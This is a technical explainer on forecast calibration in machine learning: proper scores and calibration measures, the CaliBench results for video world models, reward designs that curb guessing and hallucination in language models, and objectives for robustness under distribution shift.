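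The Brier score rewards honesty, but it doesn't isolate calibration. The correct barometer forecaster has a Brier score of 0.16 however long the records are. Hartline and colleagues wanted a measure that is lowest for honest forecasts and also shrinks to zero with more data if, and only if, the forecasts are calibrated. Their solution uses two bins with a random boundary. Pick a number q between 0 and 1, put the forecasts below q in one bin and the rest in the other, and let D be the sum of (forecast − outcome) within a bin. The measure is

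average over q of (D_low² + D_high²) / T²,

where T is the number of forecasts.

It works because the variances of independent outcomes add. If every forecast is the true probability p, D has a mean of zero in each bin, and its expected square is the sum of p(1 − p) over the days in that bin. Adding the expected squares for the two bins gives the sum over all days, wherever the boundary falls. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by moving days from one bin to another. Any bias in a bin's forecasts adds its square to the score. A squared version of ECE lacks this property because it divides by the number of forecasts in each bin, which favors putting many days into one bin.

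On the 1,000 days in the example, the expected score is 0.000241 for the honest forecaster and 0.000250 for the one who always says 0.5. These scores are close because both forecasters are calibrated. The overconfident rain forecaster's score stays near 0.018 no matter how many days pass.

### Many outcomes and long sequences

Lu and colleagues extended this approach to models that choose among many outcomes. They compute a squared, binned error for each outcome separately and then average. The top answer needs a correction because the model chooses which answer to rank first. If that answer has a true probability of q, reporting q gives an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is the same for q = 0.1 as for q = 0.9. With a hundred possible answers, a model could therefore reduce its loss by ranking an unlikely one first. Adding a penalty for wrong answers changes the expected loss to 1 − q²,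 which is lowest for the most likely answer.

With these corrected measures, the rankings of nine image classifiers were much more consistent as the number of bins changed. The guarantee about rankings holds only for models already close to calibrated. Lu and colleagues warn that language models may not meet this condition after they are fine-tuned into assistants.

The proofs also assume that outcomes are independent, but the successive steps of a rollout are not. For events in a sequence, Qiao and Zhao prove that a calibration measure can't always reward honest forecasts if it also limits the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts and gives a low error for forecasting 50% on fair coin tosses. This conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. For now, it seems safest to train on a proper score and use calibration measures only for diagnosis.

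### Dice, cards and roulette in generated video

None of these measures applies directly to a video model, because it outputs a video, not a probability. A tester has to generate many videos from the same starting point and count what happens in them. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in August 2026 by the world-model company Odyssey, does this for nine scenes with known odds. It tests six video models: Alibaba's WAN-2.7 and HappyHorse-1.0, ByteDance's SeeDance-2.0, Google's Veo 3.1, Runway's Gen-4.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super. It does not test Odyssey's own models.

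Each model made 32 videos of each scene from the same opening frame and prompt, with only the random seed changing. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read off the result, such as the face a die landed on. Its readings matched a human's on 152 of 162 sample videos. Some videos had no readable result, for example because a second ball appeared or a pendulum came apart.

For the readable videos, Sadeghi and colleagues measured the total variation distance from the true odds:

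distance = ½ × Σ |share of videos with outcome i − true probability of outcome i|.

This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to other outcomes to match the correct distribution. Veo's die landed on the same face in all 32 videos, which gives ½ × (5/6 + 5 × 1/6) = 0.83. A real die rolled 32 times would also show some distance by chance, about 0.16 on average. The table compares each model's distance with the distance expected by chance, leaving out any model with three or fewer readable videos of a scene.

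| Scene | True odds | Expected from chance alone | Best model | Worst model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball falling through pegs, realistic | 11 bins, 24.6% for the middle one | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Ball falling through pegs, animated | the same | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Ball at a fork | 50% each way | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Person at a junction | 50% each way | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Double pendulum | 50% each side | 0.07 | too few readable | too few readable |
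| Die | 1/6 for each face | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Suit of a drawn card | 1/4 for each suit | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Lottery ball | 1/20 for each number | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Roulette color | 18/37 red, 18/37 black, 1/37 green | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 had enough readable videos for a statistical test, and 28 of those were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 may be miscalibrated too, because a test on 32 videos can detect only large errors. For the falling ball, the test reliably detects only distances of about 0.49 or more.

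No model did best on every test. In HappyHorse's videos, the ball went each way equally often at the fork, but HappyHorse had the worst result on the lottery. On an overall score where a perfect model would get about 0, SeeDance did best with 0.39 and Veo worst with 0.65. That score also counts unreadable videos as errors, so it partly measures picture quality. If the unreadable videos had all turned out as favorably as possible, Runway would have come first with 0.08.

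The most common failure was collapse onto a few outcomes. On the peg boards, most models sent far too many balls into the middle bin. The die often landed on 1 or 5, the two faces visible in the opening frame. SeeDance's die landed on 1 in 56% of videos and on 2 in only 3%. When the prompt asked for a 2, it landed on 2 in three videos out of five, so SeeDance could evidently draw that face but rarely did so unprompted. HappyHorse never produced a 2, 3, 4 or 6 even on request, so it may not be able to.

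Collapse matters most to people who use world models to test self-driving cars or robots. Sadeghi (2026), in *Introducing CaliBench*, warns that a simulator that always shows the most likely outcome leaves out the rare, dangerous events that such tests are meant to find. World models can also show rare events too often. In the roulette results, green came up in 14% of WAN's readable videos and 15% of SeeDance's, although it should come up only 2.7% of the time.

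Part of the collapse comes from classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes a video follow its prompt more closely. The researchers could adjust it in only one of the six models, Cosmos, so they used that model to generate new, shorter videos of the die at several strengths. At the default strength of 6, 97% of the videos were readable and the distance was 0.31. At 9, all were readable, but the distance rose to 0.51. At 1, the distance fell to 0.17, no more than would be expected from a fair die, but only 66% of the videos were readable. Someone who needs realistic odds could use low guidance and discard the unreadable videos, provided that the die is equally likely to become unreadable on every face.

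## Which training objectives produce calibrated predictions

Training on a strictly proper score, such as log loss or the Brier score, doesn't guarantee calibrated predictions. Such a score has its lowest expected loss at the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but most models can't express the true probabilities. Training finds the best forecasts that the model can express, and those may be badly calibrated.

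Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example that is easy to retell as a rain forecast. Half of all days are wet, and a gauge gives a reading x between −3 and 3. On dry days the readings spread evenly from −3 to 1, and on wet days from −1 to 3. A reading below −1 therefore guarantees a dry day, a reading above 1 guarantees rain, and anything in between leaves the chance at one half. The forecasting model is logistic regression, which can only output

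p = 1/(1 + e^(−(ax + b))),

where training chooses a and b. Log loss is lowest at about a = 1.45 and b = 0. The forecast then climbs from 0.19 at a reading of −1 to 0.81 at a reading of 1, although the chance of rain is one half over that whole range.

With a = 0 and b = 0, the model would be calibrated, because it would predict 0.5 every day, which is correct on average. But its log loss would be 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the miscalibrated curve, so training moves away from the calibrated forecast.

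### When no correction would help

Anyone with the records could improve the gauge forecasts without looking at the gauge. Replacing every forecast below 0.19 with 0, every forecast above 0.81 with 1 and everything in between with 0.5 lowers the log loss from 0.42 to 0.35, the lowest possible. Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its forecasts like this would lower a strictly proper loss. If it rains on a share c of the days with forecast v, and c differs from v, then changing v to c lowers the loss. If c equals v, no other number gives a lower loss, because the loss is proper.

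This test is too strict for real models, which are never perfectly calibrated and can't carry out every relabeling. The main theorem therefore allows only smooth corrections. A correction η(v) is the amount added to a forecast v, and two forecasts that are 0.1 apart must get corrections that differ by at most 0.1. With y = 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, define

- gap = the model's expected Brier score − the lowest score that a smooth correction can reach
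- smooth calibration error = the largest value of E[(y − v)η(v)] for any smooth η between −1 and 1.

The smooth calibration error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model, and it doesn't jump when forecasts barely change, as the expected calibration error (ECE) can. The theorem is

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof takes a few lines. Adding η to the forecasts lowers the Brier score by

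2E[(y − v)η(v)] − E[η(v)²].

The upper bound holds because the first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error and the second can only reduce the total. For the lower bound, take any smooth η, let β = E[(y − v)η(v)], and add βη(v) to each forecast v. The score then falls by 2β² − β²E[η(v)²], which is at least β² because the absolute value of η is at most 1. For the overconfident rain forecaster, who says 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.036 and the smooth calibration error is 0.093. The theorem guarantees only that the gap lies between 0.009 and 0.19.

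A similar theorem holds for log loss if the corrections apply to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which a neural network typically computes just before it outputs a probability.

These results suggest why large networks are often calibrated even when their predictions are far from the true probabilities. A few extra layers can compute a smooth correction to a network's predictions, so if adding them and training further would hardly lower the expected loss, the network must already be nearly calibrated. This doesn't apply to logistic regression, which can't add layers because its log-odds must be a linear function of the reading. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of the argument for training that minimizes the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If the model family allows every smooth correction, and each adds at most 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration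 error is at most √λ, or 0.01 when λ = 0.0001.

The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes and the expected loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues call its link to real training heuristic, because nobody has proved that the usual training methods reach a point where no smooth correction helps. Still, past results are consistent with the distinction between training loss and expected loss. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small data sets exactly and were poorly calibrated. Many language models are trained on each piece of text only once, so their training loss is close to their expected loss, and they are often well calibrated. By the same reasoning, a world model trained with log loss on a very large set of recordings has a good chance of being calibrated, while one that has fitted a few hundred robot demonstrations exactly probably needs correcting.

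### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall and wrong in each of two cities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, ask when minimizing the Brier score also prevents this. They consider every group that a network of k nodes could pick out, using the inputs and the forecast. Let c be 1 for cases in the group and 0 for others. The forecasts p are multicalibrated with tolerance γ if

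|E[c × (y − p)]| ≤ γ

for every such group. (The full definition also allows values of c between −1 and 1.)

A network of n nodes that minimizes the expected Brier score among all networks of its size is provably multicalibrated, with tolerance √α, for groups that k nodes can pick out. This holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n. If the network's loss exceeds the minimum by ε, the tolerance becomes √(α + ε). For k = 100 and √α = 0.01, there are at most 102/0.0001 = 1,020,000 exceptions, or about 0.1% of the sizes up to a billion nodes.

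As before, a calibration error gives a way to lower the loss. If the forecasts are miscalibrated for some group, attaching the small network that identifies the group and shifting the forecasts there lowers the expected loss by more than α + ε, and makes the network slightly larger. So either the original network was not close to the best of its size, or the best achievable loss drops by more than α between the two sizes. Such drops can't happen often, because the best loss starts at no more than 1, never rises as networks grow, and can't go below 0.

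The guarantee is weak for small groups. If a group makes up a share s of all cases, its average forecast can be off by up to γ/s, where γ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 for a city that supplies half the data, but 1 for a city that supplies 1% of it, which rules out no error. A builder who cares about rare dangerous situations would have to check them separately. The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size, and does not establish how much data this takes or whether standard training methods achieve it. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training alone ensures fairness between groups.

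### Correcting afterwards or penalizing during training

The usual remedy for a miscalibrated model is to adjust its forecasts after training, using held-out data. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, chosen to minimize log loss. The overconfident forecaster's log-odds are ±4.60, when they should be ±1.39. Dividing by T = 3.3 corrects both forecasts and lowers the log loss from 0.929 to 0.500. The share of correct answers stays at 80%, because each forecast stays on the same side of 0.5.

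Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs little data, but there are many errors it can't fix. It never changes a forecast of 0.5, even if it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast. It also can't improve the gauge forecasts, because dividing their log-odds by T only changes a, and training has already found the best a. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, fails there for the same reason. Isotonic regression can replace the forecasts with any values that keep them in order. With enough held-out days, it would find the right values of 0, 0.5 and 1, but with few it can overfit.

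The alternative is to add a calibration penalty to the training loss:

loss = log loss + λ × calibration error.

But a model can reduce the penalty by giving up information. The gauge curve has a calibration error of about 0.12, the average gap between the forecast and the true chance. With λ = 3, its total loss is 0.42 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.78. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a lower loss, 0.69, so training would favor a model that ignores the gauge. In principle, a model that can express the true probabilities doesn't face this trade-off, but it can arise with small batches, because a constant forecast can have a lower ECE on a small sample than the true probabilities do.

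Correcting a model's predictions after training is usually the safer choice. It leaves the original model intact, and the builder can check on fresh data whether the correction lowered the loss. That check also measures calibration, because Błasiok and colleagues proved that a model is nearly calibrated if no smooth correction lowers its loss by much. But a correction assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the model will be used on.

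### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

Reinforcement learning can undo the calibration that log loss produced. Many language models have a training stage that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The reward is also the same whether the model gave its answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so this training doesn't keep those probabilities close to how often the answers are right.

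Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build this into an explanation of why language models state plausible falsehoods. Their argument has five steps:

1. Pretraining on log loss gives a model whose probabilities roughly match those of its training text.
2. Such a model generates errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones.
3. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not read.
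4. Most tests used to judge models afterwards give no credit for "I don't know".
5. Under that grading, guessing always beats admitting ignorance, so builders who optimize for the tests end up with models that guess.

The link between generating statements and recognizing true ones is the most original part. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text half and half with random plausible errors, and uses the model to sort them. If there are N possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/N. Then

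share of generated statements that are errors ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/N − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the 1/N threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

To see why, suppose the rule accepts a share f of the errors and rejects a share r of the valid statements. Each accepted error has a probability above the threshold of 1/N, so together they make up at least a share f of the model's output. A share r of the training text falls at or below the threshold, and so does the same share of the model's output, to within δ. Valid statements make up at most V/N of this low-probability output, because each has a probability of at most 1/N, and the rest is errors. The model's total error rate is therefore at least f + r − V/N − δ, where f + r is twice the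 sorting error.

Log loss keeps δ small for the same reason it tends to produce calibration in general. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss. V/N is also small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms from this minimum, which total about 1 percentage point with a billion training examples and about 12 with a million. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate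 is therefore only about 8%.

The evidence on grading comes from ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave nothing for "I don't know". The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to announce the confidence threshold t in the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

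which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) At t = 0.75, the guess with a 20% chance of being right would score −2.2 on average.

### Objections, and how much current models guess

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't have to hallucinate. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is a poor model of its training text. Their theorem therefore applies to pretrained models that match the text, and later training could in principle remove the errors. The theorem covers true and false statements in general, so its explanation differs between kinds of mistake. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a word has all the information it needs,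 and models that spell the word out step by step get it right.

The claim that grading leads models to guess is less certain than the mathematics. A survey of benchmarks can show that grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing results from that reward. Training with a single threshold t also teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below t. This is too coarse for a planner choosing between two routes, which needs to know whether the chance of a crash is 0.02 or 0.1.

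Current models differ widely in how much they guess, which suggests that training choices matter a lot. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on the firm's AA-Omniscience test. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates don't measure overall quality, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

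### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of a threshold, a builder can ask the model to state its confidence and score that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This is the usual reward minus a Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

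p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. A guess with a 20% chance of being correct earns an expected reward of 0.04 at a stated confidence of 0.2, but −0.58 at 0.99.

Log loss doesn't work as well here, even though it is strictly proper. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be

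p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a correct answer, minus the log loss of its stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Making a correct answer worth 5 points lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it, because log loss has no upper bound.

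Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task where a model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing at most five draws. With log loss, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect but its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34%. On HotpotQA, a real question-answering task, log loss caused no such collapse, but accuracy and calibration were both slightly worse than with the Brier score. The risk of collapse is probably greatest when most answers are uncertain.

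In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs removed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
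| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

The combined reward produced much better calibration than the right-or-wrong reward, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence when the Brier score was its only reward.

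The advantage over a separate confidence model, trained afterwards to judge the answers, is smaller. On mathematics problems, both had an ECE of 0.10, and the separate model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but using it requires running a second large model. The trained model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and on those tasks it sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

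Damani and colleagues also tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, as under Kalai and colleagues' proposal with t = 0.5, a model does better to decline when its confidence is below 0.5. The model trained this way had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA, hardly better than with the right-or-wrong reward. A threshold can discourage guessing but apparently doesn't train a model to state useful probabilities.

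### Later versions of the reward

Later experiments suggest that the Brier reward can reduce accuracy more than these results imply. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained several models on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 56.9% with the right-or-wrong reward and 54.8% with the Brier reward. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 59.5% and 52.1%.

Their own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It lowers the reward for a right answer when the two confidences differ, and for a wrong answer when confidence in the reasoning is high. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% with Llama. For Qwen2.5-7B, it also lowered the ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 on mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other tasks.

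With the extra terms, the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.4. Lowering stated confidence helps a model that is overconfident, as these models were, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the right-or-wrong training target with an estimated probability of error, because whether a single answer is right is a noisy signal of how likely the model was to be right. The model answers each question several times, and Platt scaling converts the variation in the answers' meanings into this probability. Training then rewards the model for stating the probability, without changing its answers. On the kinds of trivia questions used in training, the expected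 calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a reward based on the Brier score alone. On arithmetic problems, which the model had not trained on, it was 0.03 compared with 0.33. The two methods were about equally good at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong, so the new target improved the stated probabilities but not the model's ability to detect errors. The arithmetic result comes from one model and one data set.

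All three papers tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with short answers. Their rewards could in principle train a language world model to output its confidence that a click will open a particular page. But that confidence would apply only to the outcome the model predicted, and a planner may also need the probabilities of other outcomes.

### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

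For a world model that predicts video or positions, calibration has to hold at every distance into the future. Suppose a cup on a vibrating table moves at random, with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. Variances of independent movements add, so after 25 steps the standard deviation is 5 cm. A model that predicts a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm at every horizon is calibrated one step ahead. At 25 steps, it has an extra log loss of

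½ × (25 − 1 − ln 25) ≈ 10.4 nats.

Training only on the next step would never reveal this error.

In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) train world models to represent uncertainty when pretraining on videos without recorded actions. Many models pretrained on such videos learn to predict a single future, although the video could continue in many ways depending on what people do. Wan and colleagues instead train a probabilistic ensemble, a group of models whose combined prediction has a mean and a variance. The ensemble learns to predict frames at randomly chosen times ahead, and an additional loss encourages the predicted variance to increase the further ahead the frame is. After fine-tuning for control, their model significantly outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks from MetaWorld and RoboDesk, which involve robot arms, and the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes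 walking and balancing.

These results show that the method helps with control, but not that it is calibrated. Calibration would require outcomes at each horizon to fall within the predicted range as often as the predicted probability for that range. A variance can grow steadily and still be ten times too large, and sometimes it shouldn't grow at all. If someone drops a marble into a bowl, its position is hard to predict after half a second, but after a minute it will almost certainly be at the bottom. A loss that always pushed the variance up would make the model underconfident about where the marble ends up. A proper score at randomly chosen horizons would avoid this, since it is lowest when the variance is right, whether the variance should grow or shrink.

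Part of the variance in a rollout comes from what the model hasn't learned about the environment, not from the environment's own randomness. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes Infoprop, which uses an ensemble to estimate how much of the predicted randomness comes from each source. It removes the model's share from each prediction and tracks how much information the rollout has lost. The agent then trains only on the parts of rollouts where that loss is still small. For the cup, this would mean keeping the 5 cm of real movement in the forecast, but ending the rollout early if the ensemble's members gave conflicting estimates of how strongly the table vibrates.

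## Stability under shift: objectives that try to secure it

A model's accuracy and calibration carry over to new data only if the new data resemble the old. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. With x for the inputs and y for the outcome, the main kinds are:

- covariate shift: P(x) changes, but P(y | x) stays the same
- label shift: P(y) changes, but P(x | y) stays the same
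- a change in the relation itself: P(y | x) changes in some other way.

The barometer forecaster, who gives a 0.8 chance of rain at low pressure and 0.2 at high pressure, could face all of these kinds of shift. In a mountain town, pressure might be low on 90% of days, while the chance of rain at each reading stays the same. The forecasts remain correct under this change, which is called covariate shift.

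Label shift would occur in a dry town where it rains on 20% of days instead of half, but pressure is still low on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Wet and dry days are equally common at low pressure there (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2), so the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.5 instead of 0.8. A forecaster who knows how often it rains in the town can correct for this. The overall odds of rain are 1/4 instead of 1, so the forecaster divides the old odds at low pressure, which were 4, by 4 to get 1.

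The relation between pressure and rain changes in a city where it still rains on half of all days but the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.6. Knowing how often it rains there doesn't help the forecaster.

### When ordinary training is enough

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, write the expected loss under covariate shift in a form equivalent to

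new expected loss = Σ P_new(x) × [Σ P(y | x) × loss(forecast for x, y)],

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner sum over outcomes. Under a strictly proper score, the inner sum is lowest at the true probabilities for every x, so P_new(x) doesn't affect which forecast is best. A model that can express the true conditional probabilities, and has enough data to learn them, therefore needs no special objective.

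A model that can output only a single probability for all days does need an adjustment for the shift, because its best forecast is 0.5 where it was trained and 0.74 in the mountain town. A builder who knows how common each pressure reading is in the town can weight the training days by P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is 1.8 for low pressure and 0.2 for high. Training on the weighted days then produces a forecast of 0.74.

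Weighting can't help with inputs that never occurred in training. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives the example of a neural network that has learned to add 3-digit binary numbers without error. It may still fail on 4-digit numbers, because the training loss is the same for a network that has learned to carry and one that has memorized a table of sums.

A missing input can also make covariate shift look like a change in the relation. In the earlier example, half of the low-pressure days were humid and had a 0.95 chance of rain. In a place where all low-pressure days are humid, someone with only a barometer would find that the chance of rain on those days had risen from 0.8 to 0.95. Someone who also had a humidity sensor would see only that humid days had become more common.

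### Umbrellas are sold out

The forecaster now has a second signal, whether the local shops have sold out of umbrellas. It rains on half of all days in each of three cities, and pressure predicts rain as before. The umbrella signal agrees with rain on 95% of days in city A and 85% in city B. In city C, people buy umbrellas mostly as sunshades, so the two agree on only 10% of days.

The builder has equal amounts of data from A and B, and none from C. In the pooled data, it rains on 90% of the days when umbrellas are sold out, so a forecaster trained on umbrellas says 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the rest. These are the Brier scores:

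| Forecaster | City A | City B | Average of A and B | City C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrellas, 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Pressure, 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Testing on held-out days from A and B would favor umbrellas. Using both signals doesn't solve the problem. If their errors are independent, the best combined forecast has an average score of 0.075 in A and B, but 0.52 in C.

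Image classifiers can fail in the same way. Lopez-Paz retells a well-known example in which most training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. The classifier learns to treat green backgrounds as a sign of cows and memorizes the exceptions. It then classifies every training photograph correctly but misclassifies new photographs of cows on beaches.

### Objectives that use the differences between cities

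Each city is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own statistics. The pooled average ignores which environment a case came from, but other objectives use that information. Let Rₑ be the expected loss in environment e:

- average loss: the mean of Rₑ over the training environments
- worst-group loss: the largest Rₑ
- risk extrapolation: the mean of Rₑ + β × the variance of Rₑ
- invariant risk minimization (IRM): the mean of Rₑ, using only features for which one predictor is the best in every training environment.

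Minimizing the worst-group loss is a form of distributionally robust optimization. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) illustrates its appeal with two classifiers. The first has an error rate of 0.3 in every environment, while the second has 0 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the rest. The second has the lower average error, at 0.25, but it does no better than a coin toss in half of the environments, so minimizing the worst-group loss selects the first.

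In the rain example, however, minimizing worst-group loss still selects the umbrella-based forecast, because its worst loss in the training cities is 0.13, compared with 0.16 for the alternative. Training would lower the forecast on sold-out days from 0.9 to 0.85, the correct probability for city B, but the loss in city C would still be 0.65. Loss in the worst training city is a poor guide to loss in a city where the signal reverses.

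Risk extrapolation penalizes the umbrella forecaster for doing better in A than in B. Its losses of 0.05 and 0.13 have a mean of 0.09 and a variance of 0.0016, so with β = 100 its total is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the pressure forecaster. Training could reduce the variance by moving the umbrella forecasts closer to 0.5, but this makes them less accurate. Once β is above about 78, no forecast based on umbrellas alone has a lower total than the pressure forecaster.

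The name comes from another version of the method. As Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain, the expected loss on a mixture of environments is the same mixture of their losses. Risk extrapolation allows negative weights as well, which continues the trend from one environment to another. With a weight of −7.5 on A and 8.5 on B, the imaginary city has an umbrella agreement of

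−7.5 × 0.95 + 8.5 × 0.85 = 0.10,

and the umbrella forecaster's loss there is −7.5 × 0.05 + 8.5 × 0.13 = 0.73. That is city C exactly. The builder doesn't have to go so far. At weights of −0.5 and 1.5, the agreement is 80%, the same as for pressure, and any further extrapolation makes pressure the better choice. The method works here because C differs from B in the same direction as B differs from A. A city where pressure stopped working would lie outside anything that A and B could suggest.

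*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) tests features directly. For common losses such as squared error and log loss, its condition amounts to

E[y | features] is the same in every training environment.

Umbrella sales fail the condition because the chance of rain when umbrellas are sold out is 0.95 in A and 0.85 in B, so no single forecast is best in both. Pressure passes because the chance of rain it indicates is 0.8 in both. The condition isn't enough by itself, since a forecaster who always says 0.5 also passes. Minimizing average loss then selects pressure, which is more informative than the constant forecast.

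*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) describes a related method, CLOvE, that penalizes miscalibration in each environment. This is multicalibration with cities as the groups, and the umbrella forecast of 0.9 is miscalibrated in both A and B.

Matching the distribution of features across cities is not enough. Umbrellas are sold out on half of all days in A, B and C, so a method that matched only the distribution would accept this feature. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) studies a way of learning representations that share a geometry across environments, and similarly concludes that a shared geometry differs from a stable relation between features and outcomes.

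### Why invariance methods often fail

Finding features that satisfy the IRM condition exactly is impractical for neural networks, so builders usually use a simplified penalty called IRMv1. It multiplies all of the model's outputs by a number w and checks whether changing w from 1 would lower the loss in any environment:

IRMv1 loss = mean of [Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

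If wet days are coded as +0.5 and dry days as −0.5, the umbrella forecasts become +0.4 and −0.4. The slope is −0.04 in A, where forecasts further from zero would do better, and +0.04 in B, where forecasts closer to zero would. The squared slope is 0.0016 in both, so the penalty makes the umbrella forecaster score worse than the pressure forecaster only if λ is above about 44.

If the two cities were more alike, with agreements of 91% and 89%, λ would have to exceed about 1,100. The exact condition would still reject umbrellas, but a builder working from real data would need about 1,800 days from each city to tell those rates apart with reasonable confidence.

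Large networks make this worse. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that

squared slope ≤ 2L × total training loss,

where L limits how fast the slope can change. A network that memorizes its training data has almost no training loss, so it has almost no penalty either, whatever signals it relies on. The same problem affects worst-group loss and risk extrapolation, since losses that are near zero in every environment have a maximum and a variance near zero. Yoshida and Slavakis propose extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments, as risk extrapolation does with the losses.

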